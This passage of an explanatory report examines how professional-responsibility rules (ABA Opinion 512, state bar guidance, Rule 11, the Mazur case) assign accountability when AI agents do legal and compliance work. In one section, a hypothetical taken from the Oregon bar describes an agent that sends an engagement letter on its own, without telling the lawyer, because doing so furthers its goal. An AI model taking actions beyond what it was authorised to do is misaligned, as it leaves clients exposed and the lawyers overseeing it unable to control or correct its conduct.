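# What Happens to Accountability When AI Agents Perform Legal and Compliance Work

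## Legal and compliance work, AI agents, and what accountability requires

Lawyers advise clients, negotiate and draft contracts, and represent people and companies in court. Compliance officers work inside banks, drug makers, hospitals and other organisations, where they write policies, test whether staff follow them, and prepare the records that regulators may ask to see. In both fields the law assigns duties to particular people. A lawyer can lose their licence, and a chief executive who certifies a company's financial reports can be prosecuted for knowingly certifying false ones.

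AI agents now do part of this work, but writers disagree about what counts as an agent. O'Grady and O'Grady (2025), in *Agentic Workflows in the Practice of Law*, use the word for any discrete tool that applies a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to complete a task. They see little use in separating tools from actors, since the difference between a program that writes an email and an "autonomous" one can be "little more than the ability to hit send". That difference is small as engineering, but it matters a great deal for responsibility, because sending is the last point at which a person could have stopped the email. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, uses a much narrower definition. The summary page of its *The future of agentic AI in legal practice* describes agentic systems as ones that set goals, and plan and carry out strategies,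 without human instruction. Very little software in a law office does that.

The most useful definition lies between the two: an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, for example by searching files, sending messages or submitting forms, where a chatbot only answers a prompt. (Lawyers also use "agent" for a person who has authority to act for someone else. An AI agent is not one of those.)

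### Two jobs, step by step

Suppose a supplier sends a draft services agreement to a company's legal department. Anthropic, an AI company, has published instructions for reviewing such contracts, called *review-contract*, which have an agent check a contract against the user's own negotiating rules. The agent first loads the department's playbook, which sets out the department's standard position on each kind of clause, how far the department will compromise, and which problems must go to someone senior. If there is no playbook, the agent falls back on general commercial standards, according to a summary of a closely related Anthropic tool, *contract-review*.

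It then reviews the clauses with the most money or risk at stake: the cap on liability, the indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses), ownership of intellectual property, data protection, termination and governing law. It also looks for clauses that interact, such as an indemnity that sits outside the liability cap and so makes the cap worthless. The agent grades each departure from the playbook green for acceptable, yellow for negotiate or red for escalate. For those worth contesting, it drafts replacement wording with a reason and a fallback position, and ranks the edits by priority. Eigent AI's *Legal Work Plugin*, which repackages the same instructions, lists connections to Slack, Box, Egnyte, Jira and Microsoft 365, so the agent can work in the systems where a company keeps its files, messages and tasks. Anthropic tells users to have qualified legal professionals review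 all of the analysis before relying on it.

A lawyer using a chatbot for the same job would choose which clauses to ask about, paste them in one at a time, and read each suggestion. The agent gives her a finished list of graded clauses. If it has graded a dangerous clause green and she reviews only the yellow and red items, she will not see the mistake.

The compliance example is an annual control report. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud, for instance a rule that two people must approve any payment above a certain size. US law requires the management of most listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result. An agent that prepared such a report would go through steps like these:

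1. It pulls up the list of controls and last year's findings.
2. It collects evidence from the company's systems, such as payment records, approval logs and lists of who has access to what.
3. It draws a sample, say 40 payments out of 6,000, and checks each one for two approvals.
4. It messages the responsible employee where an approval is missing, and reads the reply.
5. It records each exception and grades how serious it is.
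6. It drafts the report and sends it to the executives who must sign.

A chatbot is used at step six, if at all, to write up the findings of human testers. An agent does the testing itself, which involves most of the judgement, such as deciding whether an approval that arrived two days late counts as an exception or whether the employee's explanation is good enough. If the exceptions together amount to what US rules call a material weakness, management is not allowed to describe its controls as effective, so a lenient grade at step five can change the conclusion that an executive signs.

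In *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal*, Warren distinguishes chatbots from agents by when a human is involved. A user goes back and forth with a chatbot, while an agent needs human input only at points fixed in advance. Some agents also start work without a request. Anthropic's legal plugins, for example, include designs for agents that run on a schedule and monitor contract renewals, court dockets and regulatory news.

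### How many organisations use agents

The most direct figure comes from the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026). The institute is the research arm of a company that sells software to lawyers and accountants. In October and November 2025, it surveyed 1,514 people in 27 countries who worked in law firms, tax firms, government legal departments, and corporate legal, tax and risk departments. Fifteen percent said their organisation already used agentic AI, and another 53% said it was planning or considering it. The share already using generative AI in general was 40%. Risk assessment and reporting, which includes control reports, ranked fifth among the uses of agents.

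Fifteen percent is probably too high for late 2025, because the institute drew the sample from Thomson Reuters' own lists and screened out people unfamiliar with AI, and because some respondents answered about chatbots when asked about agents. It may well be too low for late 2026, because the survey is now a year old and the number for generative AI had nearly doubled in the year before it.

The Law Society's researchers found no evidence that anyone in UK legal practice was using agentic AI. The apparent contradiction is mostly a matter of definition. *AI in Legal Practice* (Tombs, 2026) summarises their finding that what vendors sold as agentic, including some contract analysis, was usually generative AI working through a structured sequence under a lawyer's supervision. The contract reviewer described above would not count as agentic by the Law Society's definition, but it still makes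 dozens of choices that no lawyer sees individually.

Figures for AI of any kind are much higher, and people often quote them as if they were about agents. LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a mid-2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals, puts adoption at 94%. Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026) found that 86% of 300 US in-house legal professionals use generative AI for legal work. Both companies sell such tools. The figure for unapproved use is perhaps the most important for accountability, because organisations cannot supervise tools they do not know about. In March and April 2026, Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,816 professionals in law, tax, audit, compliance and related fields, and 34% said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved and could not see, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026).

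### What accountability consists of

In everyday use, "accountability" can mean almost anything good about an institution. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave it a narrower definition that can be checked in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences is essential, even if the forum never imposes any, because it distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information.

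He also insists that transparency alone is not accountability. This matters for AI agents because vendors offer activity logs as the answer to worries about oversight. A log can help a forum find out what happened, but somebody still has to answer to the forum for it.

On this account, accountability in legal work requires an identifiable person, a duty to explain, a forum that judges, and consequences. A fifth requirement, which Bovens does not list, is enough control over the work that the person could have done otherwise. Bovens does discuss control, but he means a superior's power over the actor, and he treats accountability as one form of it. The fifth requirement is the most open to dispute, because the law often makes people pay for things they could not have prevented. An employer normally owes damages for an employee's careless driving on the job, however carefully it chose the driver.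 So a lawyer who loses money or a licence over an agent's hidden error is still accountable in Bovens's sense. But without some control, the lawyer is penalised despite having done nothing wrong, and can learn nothing from the penalty except to stop using the agent.

Bovens calls a related difficulty the "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to a result, outsiders can rarely work out who did what. When an agent reviews a contract, the contributors include the model's developer, the vendor that packaged it, whoever wrote the playbook, the junior lawyer who ran it and the partner who approved it. Bovens describes several ways for a forum to assign responsibility in such cases, among them holding the organisation liable as a whole, calling the person at the top to account for everyone below, and judging each individual by their own contribution. He considers the last the most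 morally adequate, since the others can punish people out of proportion to what they did. Legal practice relies on all three, but AI agents cause the most difficulty for individual accountability, because the largest contribution may come from something that cannot appear before any forum.

### Four forums, and why an agent can appear in none of them

A lawyer who gets something wrong may have to answer in four places.

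The court hearing a case can impose sanctions, such as a fine, an order to pay the other side's costs, or the loss of the filing. A New York court did so in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, after lawyers submitted judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented.

The licensing body can discipline lawyers, up to taking away their right to practise (disbarment in the US, striking off in England). The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which investigates solicitors in England and Wales, received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal. Some of these reports may not lead to a finding of misuse.

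The client can sue the lawyer for negligence. The forum is again formally a court, but the client decides whether to bring the case and must show that the lawyer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss. The consequence is damages, which an insurer often pays.

The regulator of the client's industry, such as a securities or data protection authority, can bring enforcement action, which may end in a fine, an order to change practices or a ban from the industry. This forum matters most for compliance officers, many of whom hold no licence that could be revoked. The distinction between licensing bodies and business regulators is not strict, since the SRA both licenses solicitors and regulates law firms.

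A single mistake can lead to several forms of accountability. In the LexisNexis survey report, Tony Randle, a director at the law firm Shoosmiths, lists negligence claims, regulatory breach and court sanctions among the possible results of an AI error. In the 2025 *Ayinde* judgment, the English High Court wrote that it would usually be appropriate to refer lawyers to the regulator if they cite false cases. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a formal warning to the profession, repeats that passage.

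None of this can happen to the agent. The SRA writes in the same warning that "AI has no separate legal personality", and US law likewise does not treat an AI system as a person who can be sued. An agent has no money to pay a fine and no licence to lose. It can produce text that explains its steps, which is sometimes useful, but it owes nobody that explanation. Its owner can switch it off or change its instructions, but no forum is involved. The developer does not offer to take responsibility either. According to the notice that accompanies the Anthropic plugins, responsibility for the legal positions in the work lies with the attorney, not with the plugin or the company.

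### The duties

For American lawyers, most of the duties come from the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) publishes. The ABA is a voluntary association, so its rules are not binding on their own. Each state adopts its own version, usually by order of its highest court and often with changes, so lawyers in Texas and New York follow similar but not identical rules. The ABA also issues advisory opinions on how the rules apply, including one on generative AI in 2024. Solicitors in England and Wales follow the Solicitors Regulation Authority's codes of conduct, which cover much of the same ground.

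The duties that matter most when an agent does the work are these:

- **Supervision** (Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3): make reasonable efforts to see that the people and services one relies on meet one's own professional obligations.
- **Candor** (Rule 3.3): make no knowingly false statement of fact or law to a court, and correct any already made.
- **Confidentiality** (Rule 1.6): reveal nothing about a client's matter without authority.
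- **Conflicts of interest** (chiefly Rules 1.7 to 1.10): do not act where a duty to another client, or one's own interest, endangers loyalty to this one.
- **Gatekeeping**: refuse the approval, signature or service that a wrongdoer needs. This duty comes from securities law and similar statutes more than from the Model Rules, and falls on auditors and executives as well as lawyers.

All of these duties stay with the human when an agent does the work, and regulators say so plainly, but that doesn't mean the human can still carry them out. The Law Society's researchers described lawyers as a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb the impact, because they take the blame for outputs they cannot meaningfully audit. Yazad Bajina, who works for the legal software company Kord, writes in *Is the legal profession ready for agentic AI?* that "Responsibility you have no way to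 exercise is not accountability at all."

One reasonable reply is that control can come earlier. A lawyer who could not have caught a particular error still chose to use the agent, chose its permissions, and could have required a person to approve anything before it was sent. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from the legal software vendor Filevine, argues for this kind of supervision, with limits set before the agent starts and a record of each step it takes. Tombs would likewise base accountability on evidence, so that a lawyer can answer for the work with a record of the sources, the reasoning and the points of human judgement. But he also agrees with the Law Society's researchers that the more closely a lawyer supervises an agent, the less autonomy it has and the less time it saves, which counts against the simple version of this reply.

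A person who remains responsible for work done by an agent may be able to fulfill some duties but not others. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a minute or two before filing, but once an agent has sent a client's secret to the wrong address, checking cannot undo the disclosure.

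## Delegating to an agent: the duty to supervise

Lawyers delegated work long before they had AI agents, and American rules let them delegate a great deal to people without a law licence. Model Rule 5.5 forbids unlicensed practice, but a comment to it allows this delegation as long as the lawyer supervises the work and remains responsible for it. Otherwise, a paralegal who drafted a will would be practising law illegally.

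### How responsibility passes down a law firm

Suppose a partner asks a junior lawyer to prepare a motion, and the junior lawyer asks a paralegal to collect the client's payment records. Model Rule 5.1 governs the partner's duty towards the junior lawyer, and Model Rule 5.3 governs the junior lawyer's duty towards the paralegal. The two rules have the same structure:

1. Partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to see that the firm has measures in place, such as policies and training, that give reasonable assurance of compliance.
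2. A lawyer who directly supervises someone must make reasonable efforts to see that this person's conduct fits the lawyer's professional obligations.
3. A lawyer answers for the other person's breach only on certain conditions. The lawyer must have ordered the conduct, or approved it while knowing what happened, or (as a manager or direct supervisor) known of it in time to limit the harm and failed to act.

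If the junior lawyer instructed the paralegal properly and checked his work sensibly, she has not broken Rule 5.3 when he alters a payment record, even if the altered record reaches the court. A comment to California's version of Rule 5.1, which the State Bar of California has published with its proposed AI amendments, expressly excludes vicarious responsibility, meaning responsibility for someone else's act when one is not at fault.

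Bar associations repeatedly write that the lawyer remains "fully responsible" for delegated work. That is true of the work itself. The client can sue the firm over a paralegal's error, the court will look to the lawyer who signed the motion, and the lawyer must correct the record. Discipline for poor supervision, however, depends on the lawyer's own failure to supervise. A lawyer can therefore bear the full cost of an agent's mistake without being disciplined, while a lawyer who never supervised an agent can be in breach even if it made no mistakes.

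When law firms began to outsource work, the rules on supervision had to extend to people outside the firm. In Formal Opinion 08-451 (2008), the ABA's ethics committee concluded that lawyers may outsource document review, research and drafting, including to companies abroad, as long as the client still receives competent representation. Because lawyers cannot directly watch another company's staff, the committee shifted much of the effort to before the work starts. It advised lawyers to check the provider's references, ask how it hires and protects information, and consider interviewing the people who will do the work or visiting the premises. It also thought the client would usually have to consent before confidential information left the firm.

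In 2012 the ABA widened Rule 5.3 again, changing its title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance" and extending its comments to technology-enabled services, such as an internet service that stores client files (Meyers and Adler, 2026, *Who supervises the system?*). Such a service does a narrow job predictably, so the lawyer can choose a careful provider, sign a suitable contract and then mostly leave it alone.

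Meyers and Adler, the chief executive and the director of AI governance at the law firm Akerman, argue that the profession built its framework around people and bounded tools. They argue that an agent is neither, since it has "no license to lose or judgment to train" but acts across a whole workflow. A junior lawyer who is unsure whether a client would want a concession has her own reasons to ask first, including her career. An outsourcing company could lose its contract. Supervisors rely partly on these motives when they delegate to humans, usually without thinking about it, and have to replace them with something else when they delegate to an agent.

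### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The ABA's ethics committee first addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but state bars have borrowed heavily from it. It covers tools that produce text or other content in response to a prompt, and it focuses on competence, the duty under Rule 1.1 to bring the necessary knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation to a client's matter.

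According to the committee, lawyers must have a reasonable, up-to-date understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, though they need not become AI experts. They must also check its output, and how much depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses a tool built for legal work to generate ideas may need to check less, particularly if experience with the tool gives good reason to trust it.

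The committee's most useful example is a lawyer who has a tool summarise a large number of long contracts. She need not read every contract if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the documents and found them accurate. The committee thus concedes that a lawyer may rely on output no human has checked if the tool has passed a test, although a small sample is often weaker evidence than one would hope. The example also concerns a task where a mistake has no effect until the lawyer uses the summary, so the committee did not have to consider a tool that sends its summaries to the other side.

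Lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims, or do anything else that requires a lawyer's personal judgement, however thoroughly they have tested it.

The rest of the opinion applies other duties in turn:

- **Confidentiality:** lawyers need the client's informed consent before they put the client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough.
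- **Communication:** lawyers must tell a client about their use of AI if the client asks, and also when the output will influence an important decision in the case.
- **Candor:** lawyers must check citations and correct errors that have reached a court.
- **Fees:** a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for the fifteen minutes spent instructing the tool and the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved.
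- **Supervision:** managers must set clear policies on the use of AI, and supervisors must see that lawyers and other staff have training.

For outside vendors, the committee reused its outsourcing advice, which includes checking references, reviewing security policies and learning about the vendor's hiring practices. Some of this advice suits AI agents poorly. A lawyer who knows a software company's hiring practices can infer something about who might read the client's files, but almost nothing about whether the company's agent will misread an indemnity clause.

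### Colorado and Oregon

On January 8, 2026, Colorado became the first US jurisdiction to address AI in its lawyer ethics rules, according to *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026). The chair of the subcommittee that drafted the change wrote the article with the chair of its parent committee and a justice of the state's supreme court. The court approved a new paragraph in the introductory part of the rules, under which a lawyer who uses technology "directly or indirectly" in legal services "may be held accountable for a resulting violation". It also revised one comment to Rule 1.1 and added another. The new comment lists ten rules that can apply when lawyers use AI, including both supervision rules, and states that relying on technology does not reduce a lawyer's duty of independent judgement.

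The three authors call the amendments "modest and neutral", which is fair because the court did not change the wording of any rule. Comments and introductory paragraphs guide the interpretation of the rules, and careless use of an agent could already breach Rule 5.3 in December 2025. The drafting committee intended this, because it started from the principle that the rules apply whatever the technology and wanted to avoid new amendments each time the technology changed. As a result, a Colorado lawyer learns from the amendments that she is accountable, but very little about what she should do.

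The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Formal Opinion 2026-208), which the bar's governors approved in February 2026, covers the chatbots that law firms put on their websites to answer enquiries and take in clients. Lawyers may use these chatbots, but they must understand how the chatbot stores information, investigate its vendor and any other companies whose software it runs on, and be able to monitor and change its answers.

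The bar applies Rule 5.3 to the company that provides the chatbot, treating it as an outsourced service. Some chatbots use agents that may draft and send an email or a letter without specific prompting. Given the supervision rule, the bar considers it "prudent", but not mandatory, to make such autonomous actions subject to a lawyer's approval. Elsewhere it assumes that messages will go out unapproved, since it suggests that the system should automatically notify a responsible lawyer whenever an exchange might have created a lawyer-client relationship. Trained staff may review those exchanges in the lawyer's place.

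### California's guidance and its two drafts

California has gone further than any other state in writing about agents, and its drafts best show how hard it is to turn the advice into a rule. The process began with a letter of August 22, 2025, in which the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider adding its 2023 advice on generative AI to the comments to the rules. The court also asked the bar to consider comments on "agentic AI". The bar's ethics committee put its advice on agents into a new edition of the guidance and proposed changes to the comments separately, according to the staff report that reproduces the letter, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026).

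The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the bar's trustees approved in May, gives the most detailed instructions on agents of any American bar guidance so far. Under the guidance, lawyers must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, prepare and file pleadings or otherwise act as a representative without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review". No document may go to a court without a lawyer's approval. Lawyers must understand when an agent can act without a prompt, which data it can reach and how it tends to fail, and reassess it periodically because vendors change their systems. More autonomous systems need more oversight. A junior lawyer may not use an agent improperly just because a partner said to.

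The guidance is a resource for lawyers and does not have the force of a rule. The proposed comments would carry more weight, and the committee has drafted the key one twice. Under the March 2026 draft, a lawyer using any technology "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. On his blog LawSites (2026), the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi called this a strict standard and noted that it had no exception for routine or low-stakes tasks. He also pointed out that the draft did not mention agents, despite the court's letter, though he thought the duties of verification and supervision would plainly cover a lawyer whose agent researches and drafts a brief.

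In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens (2026) considers the omission a serious flaw. He works for Steno, a company that sells services to litigators, so he has an interest in lighter rules, but the problem he raises is real. An agent that researches and drafts a brief makes many choices before the lawyer sees anything. If "output" means the finished brief, the lawyer can comply with the comment and still miss an error in the agent's earlier reasoning, such as dropping a line of cases after a poor search. If "output" includes every intermediate step, the lawyer has to redo the work, and there is no point in using the agent. Stephens wants an explicit exception under which thorough verification of the final product is enough.

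His choice between checking only the finished brief and checking every step is too stark. A lawyer could also read the agent's list of rejected cases or repeat one search in five, and Opinion 512 already encourages lawyers to match the check to the task. His worry that the bar might hold partners strictly liable for each decision the software makes has little basis, since California's supervision rules call for reasonable efforts. But he is right that a lawyer reading the March text could not tell which checks it required.

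Stephens published on July 2 but quoted the March text, which the committee had replaced with new wording on June 12. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the committee made the change in response to public comments. Under the new wording, competence requires a lawyer who uses AI to "exercise professional judgment over all aspects of that use", including what goes into the system and what comes out.

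The comment no longer imposes a general duty to verify every output. It still expressly requires lawyers to verify the authorities they cite, whether to a court, a client or anyone else. It also now covers "all aspects" of use, which for an agent would include decisions about its instructions, its access to files and its permission to send things. Those decisions matter more for an agent than a final check of the text, so the new wording suits agents better than the March wording did, though the committee still does not mention them. A lawyer could exercise her judgement by deciding that certain steps need no checking. But the wording is vague, and a disciplinary body could use "all aspects" to find fault with almost anything in hindsight.

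The guidance, which the trustees approved a month earlier, still makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". If the June comment takes effect as written, California's non-binding guidance will be stricter than its official comments. A cautious lawyer will follow the guidance, but a lawyer with thousands of routine documents to process has a decent argument that she doesn't have to.

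The committee did not change its March versions of the proposed comments on candor and the two supervision rules. The supervision comments would require firms to have internal procedures for AI and lawyers to instruct their nonlawyer staff in its use. Another proposed comment, on confidentiality, addresses when putting information into an AI system counts as revealing it. The second comment period closed on August 6. The proposal then has to go to the bar's trustees, and it takes effect only if the California Supreme Court adopts it. *Use AI?* (2026), from the California Courts Newsroom, still described the new rules as "on the horizon" in its September 3 headline.

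The state's legislature moved faster. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the governor has signed Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI but allows them to use it for assistance, and it requires reasonable steps to verify what the AI produces. The law firm Holland & Knight reads the ban as leaving research, drafting and document review open to AI as long as the lawyer supplies the legal judgement. The hard cases for agents will be tasks that combine such work with legal judgement. An agent that decides which of 6,000 documents the other side is entitled to see is reviewing documents, but it is also applying a legal test to each one.

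Other bars have since issued or proposed guidance on AI. The Alabama State Bar's formal opinion encourages lawyers to use AI and concentrates on honest billing, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*. Florida may end up with the firmest limits. The Florida Bar's ethics committee is due to vote in December 2026 on an advisory opinion that says agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, expects a final vote in the spring if the committee approves it. California's guidance would permit some of these tasks under meaningful supervision, so the two largest states to have considered agents may disagree about whether supervision can ever be enough. A New York City Bar committee wants to settle such differences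 nationally by adding an AI framework to the Model Rules, as Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reported in August.

### Is an agent a tool or an assistant?

These texts reflect a disagreement about which rule applies. If an agent is a tool, like a database, the lawyer's duty of competence under Rule 1.1 requires her to know how to use it. If it is an assistant, like a paralegal, Rule 5.3 requires her to supervise it.

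California bases the duty to supervise agents on the duty of competence. In a footnote to the guidance, the State Bar's committee says that it uses "supervise" in its ordinary sense, and that "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". This fits the state's rule on supervision, which still has the title "Nonlawyer Assistants" that the ABA dropped in 2012, and whose comment lists people such as secretaries, investigators and interns. In its first opinion on generative AI, in January 2024, the Florida Bar acknowledged that its Rule 5.3 defines a nonlawyer assistant as a person, but thought that many of the same standards still offered useful guidance. Oregon avoids the difficulty by applying Rule 5.3 to the vendor, since a company can sign a contract and answer questions. However, the vendor does not usually know what its customer's agent is doing at a given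 time.

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, group nonlawyers, vendors and "automated systems" under one guideline on supervision. A separate guideline covers agentic AI and "systems authorized to act". Drawing the line at authority to act seems to me only partly right. It identifies the cases in which review afterwards comes too late, but a system that only grades clauses can do as much damage as one that sends emails.

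### The engagement letter nobody asked for

An example from the Oregon State Bar is a good test of whether the label matters. A lawyer gives an agent the goal of engaging a person as a client. The system creates one sub-agent to gather the person's details, another to draft an engagement letter, and a third to enter the information in the firm's client records. Because sending the letter would further the goal, the system sends it without telling the lawyer.

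Suppose the recipient was hurt in a car accident and has three weeks left to sue. In Oregon a lawyer-client relationship depends on the client's reasonable belief, and a person who holds a letter from a law firm agreeing to represent her has good reason to believe that she has a lawyer. The firm now owes her competence, diligence and communication. If nobody reads the agent's outgoing mail for a month, she loses her claim. (The firm may also have taken on someone whose opponent it already represents.)

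If the agent is a tool, the inquiry is about the lawyer's understanding and judgement. If she did not know that it could send letters, she deployed something she did not understand. If she knew and left the permission on, she has to explain why. If the vendor added the ability in an update, the issue is whether she reassessed the system as often as she should have.

If the agent is an assistant, the lawyer has to show reasonable efforts to keep its conduct in line with her own obligations. She would probably fail here too, since a firm that let a new secretary send engagement letters without approval would look careless. But she would not automatically be responsible for the sending itself, because she set a goal without ordering the letter and could not approve or stop something she did not know about. That changes if she finds the letter in the sent folder the next morning and does nothing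 while a phone call could still prevent the harm. The automatic notice that Oregon recommends would therefore protect the client, but once the lawyer received it, she could no longer claim ignorance. A firm cannot safely switch the notices off, since that would weaken its claim to have made reasonable efforts.

Either way, the lawyer should find out what the agent can do, and withhold its permission to send letters or require a person to approve each one. Withholding permission is safer than telling the agent to ask first, because an AI system follows instructions most of the time but not always, and it cannot send a letter without access to outgoing mail.

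Whether a state applies the duty to supervise or the duty of competence to an agent's work affects who can face discipline and how serious a lapse must be. Under Rule 5.3, managers who never used the agent can be in breach if the firm had no measures in place to supervise it. The duty of competence covers a lawyer's own work, so a state that relies on it needs another way to hold managers responsible. In California, the proposed comment on AI procedures under Rule 5.1 would provide one.

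California's competence rule, Rule 1.1, also has an unusually high threshold. A lawyer breaks it only by failing to perform competently on purpose, recklessly, with gross negligence, or repeatedly. A lawyer who once, through ordinary carelessness, left an agent free to send engagement letters might therefore not have broken it. The same lapse in supervising a secretary could breach Rule 5.3, which a lawyer can break by failing just once to make reasonable efforts. It is hard to believe that the committee meant to hold lawyers to a looser standard for supervising agents than for supervising staff. Most states would not have this problem, because the Model Rule on competence has no such threshold.

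Treating agents as assistants also has a drawback. Lawyers rightly learn to trust a paralegal who has handled fifty intakes carefully, because that person will probably notice if the fifty-first is strange. An agent with the same record may handle the strange case exactly like the others, so a lawyer who supervises it as she would a person is likely to relax too early. Managers should probably be answerable under the supervision rule, with the reasonableness of their supervision judged by the standards for a tool, including testing, restricted permissions and fresh checks after each update.

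### England: the Mazur litigation

The English courts recently had to decide how far supervision can substitute for a licence, in a case unrelated to AI. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain activities to authorised people, and anyone else who carries them out commits an offence. One of these activities is the conduct of litigation, which includes starting court proceedings and taking the formal steps that follow. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a law firm sued two former clients for unpaid fees and hired a second firm to run the claim. The second firm's employee who handled it was experienced but not an authorised solicitor, and the clients objected.

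In September 2025 the High Court agreed with them, ruling that working for an authorised firm did not entitle the employee to conduct litigation, even under a solicitor's supervision. He could only support a solicitor who was conducting the case. The decision alarmed firms that had for decades given whole caseloads of debt and injury claims to paralegals and legal executives. CILEX, the legal executives' professional body, appealed.

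The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2026. An unauthorised person may carry out the tasks that make up litigation on behalf of an authorised lawyer, provided the lawyer keeps responsibility for them and properly directs and supervises the work. The lawyer is then, in law, the person conducting the litigation. These conditions are close to the American condition for delegating to paralegals.

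The reasoning of both courts bears on software, though neither was considering it. Under the High Court's approach, firms would have had to ask of every step whether the agent was supporting a solicitor or running the case, and letting an agent issue claims by itself would have been hard to defend. The Court of Appeal's approach leaves more room for agents, because it depends on the solicitor's relationship to the work and not on who or what performs each task. A solicitor who sets an agent's limits, follows its cases and can stop it has a good argument that she is conducting the litigation, but that argument is poor if her name is on the file and she has never looked at the claims the agent issues and settles. The court would then have to decide who was conducting the litigation. It could not be the agent, which cannot commit an offence, so suspicion would fall on the firm or the company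 that supplied the software.

In 2025 the SRA accepted one version of this arrangement when it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to pursue small unpaid debts through the English courts. The system acts only with the client's approval, it may not propose case law, and named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces. The client's approval guards against unwanted action, but a shopkeeper chasing an unpaid invoice cannot tell whether a claim form is legally sound. Under the Court of Appeal's test, the solicitors are still responsible for its soundness, and how much they must check will depend on how routine the claims are.

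## The signature on a court filing and the duty of candor

When a lawyer supervises an agent for months, it can be hard to say at what point she has done too little. Court filings are simpler because a named person has to sign each one. By signing a filing in a federal trial court, a lawyer makes several promises under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and she can break them without knowing that anything in the filing is false. However, she breaches the duty of candor under Model Rule 3.3 only if she acts knowingly. When an agent does both the research and the checking, a lawyer can easily sign a brief without knowing that it contains false statements.

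### What the signature promises

At least one lawyer must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper in her own name, or the party must sign if it has no lawyer. Richmond (2025), in *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, quotes the central passage, under which the signer certifies the paper to the best of her "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The certification covers four points:

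- She is not filing the paper for an improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Existing law supports the legal arguments, or there is a serious argument for changing it.
- Evidence supports the factual claims, or probably will after further investigation.
- Any denials of the other side's facts have a similar basis.

A lawyer makes this certification by signing or filing a paper, and again by "later advocating" it. If she relies on a brief at a hearing after learning that it cites a fictitious case, she breaks the rule then, even if she was careful when she filed it.

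The test is what a reasonable lawyer would have done with the time and information available, so an honest mistake can still be a breach. A lawyer who files a complaint on the last day allowed may be excused for investigating the facts only briefly, but she almost certainly had time to look up the cases she cites.

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why this duty is personal. A lawyer, Ray LeFlore, had signed papers accusing his client's opponents of forging the client's signature. The trial judge found that LeFlore had not investigated the accusation sufficiently and imposed a $100,000 sanction on his firm, later moving half of it to LeFlore himself. The Supreme Court ruled, with one dissent, that only the individual signer could be sanctioned. Justice Scalia wrote that the signer cannot leave it to "some trusted subordinate" to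 decide whether a paper is sound, because by signing he represents that he has applied his own judgement. Scalia said the rule was meant to make clear to the lawyer that the responsibility was not a "team effort".

Justice Marshall replied in dissent that the threat of sanctions against the firm would encourage it to monitor its lawyers, and that a court could hold both accountable. The drafters of the rule sided with him on that issue in 1993, but they also had broader reasons for rewriting it. The New York City Bar Association's *Report on 1993 Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure* (2023) quotes a scholar as saying that most commentators thought the 1983 version, which made sanctions mandatory, had become "a tool of abuse". A court that sanctions a lawyer must now also hold the firm responsible unless there are exceptional circumstances. Sanctions are now discretionary, and a lawyer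 whose opponent asks for them has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper.

Signers still cannot delegate their own duty after the 1993 change. Lawyers routinely sign briefs that associates have researched, and they are not expected to redo the research, but they must decide for themselves whether the brief is fit to file. The same reasoning would apply to a brief researched by an agent, even one that checked citations better than any associate.

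### Candor, element by element

Under Model Rule 3.3(a)(1), a lawyer may not knowingly tell a tribunal anything false about the facts or the law, and she must correct any false statement on a material point that she made to it earlier (reproduced in Alonso and Helfer, 2020, *Lawyer's Obligation to Avoid Counselling or Assisting in a Crime or Fraud*).

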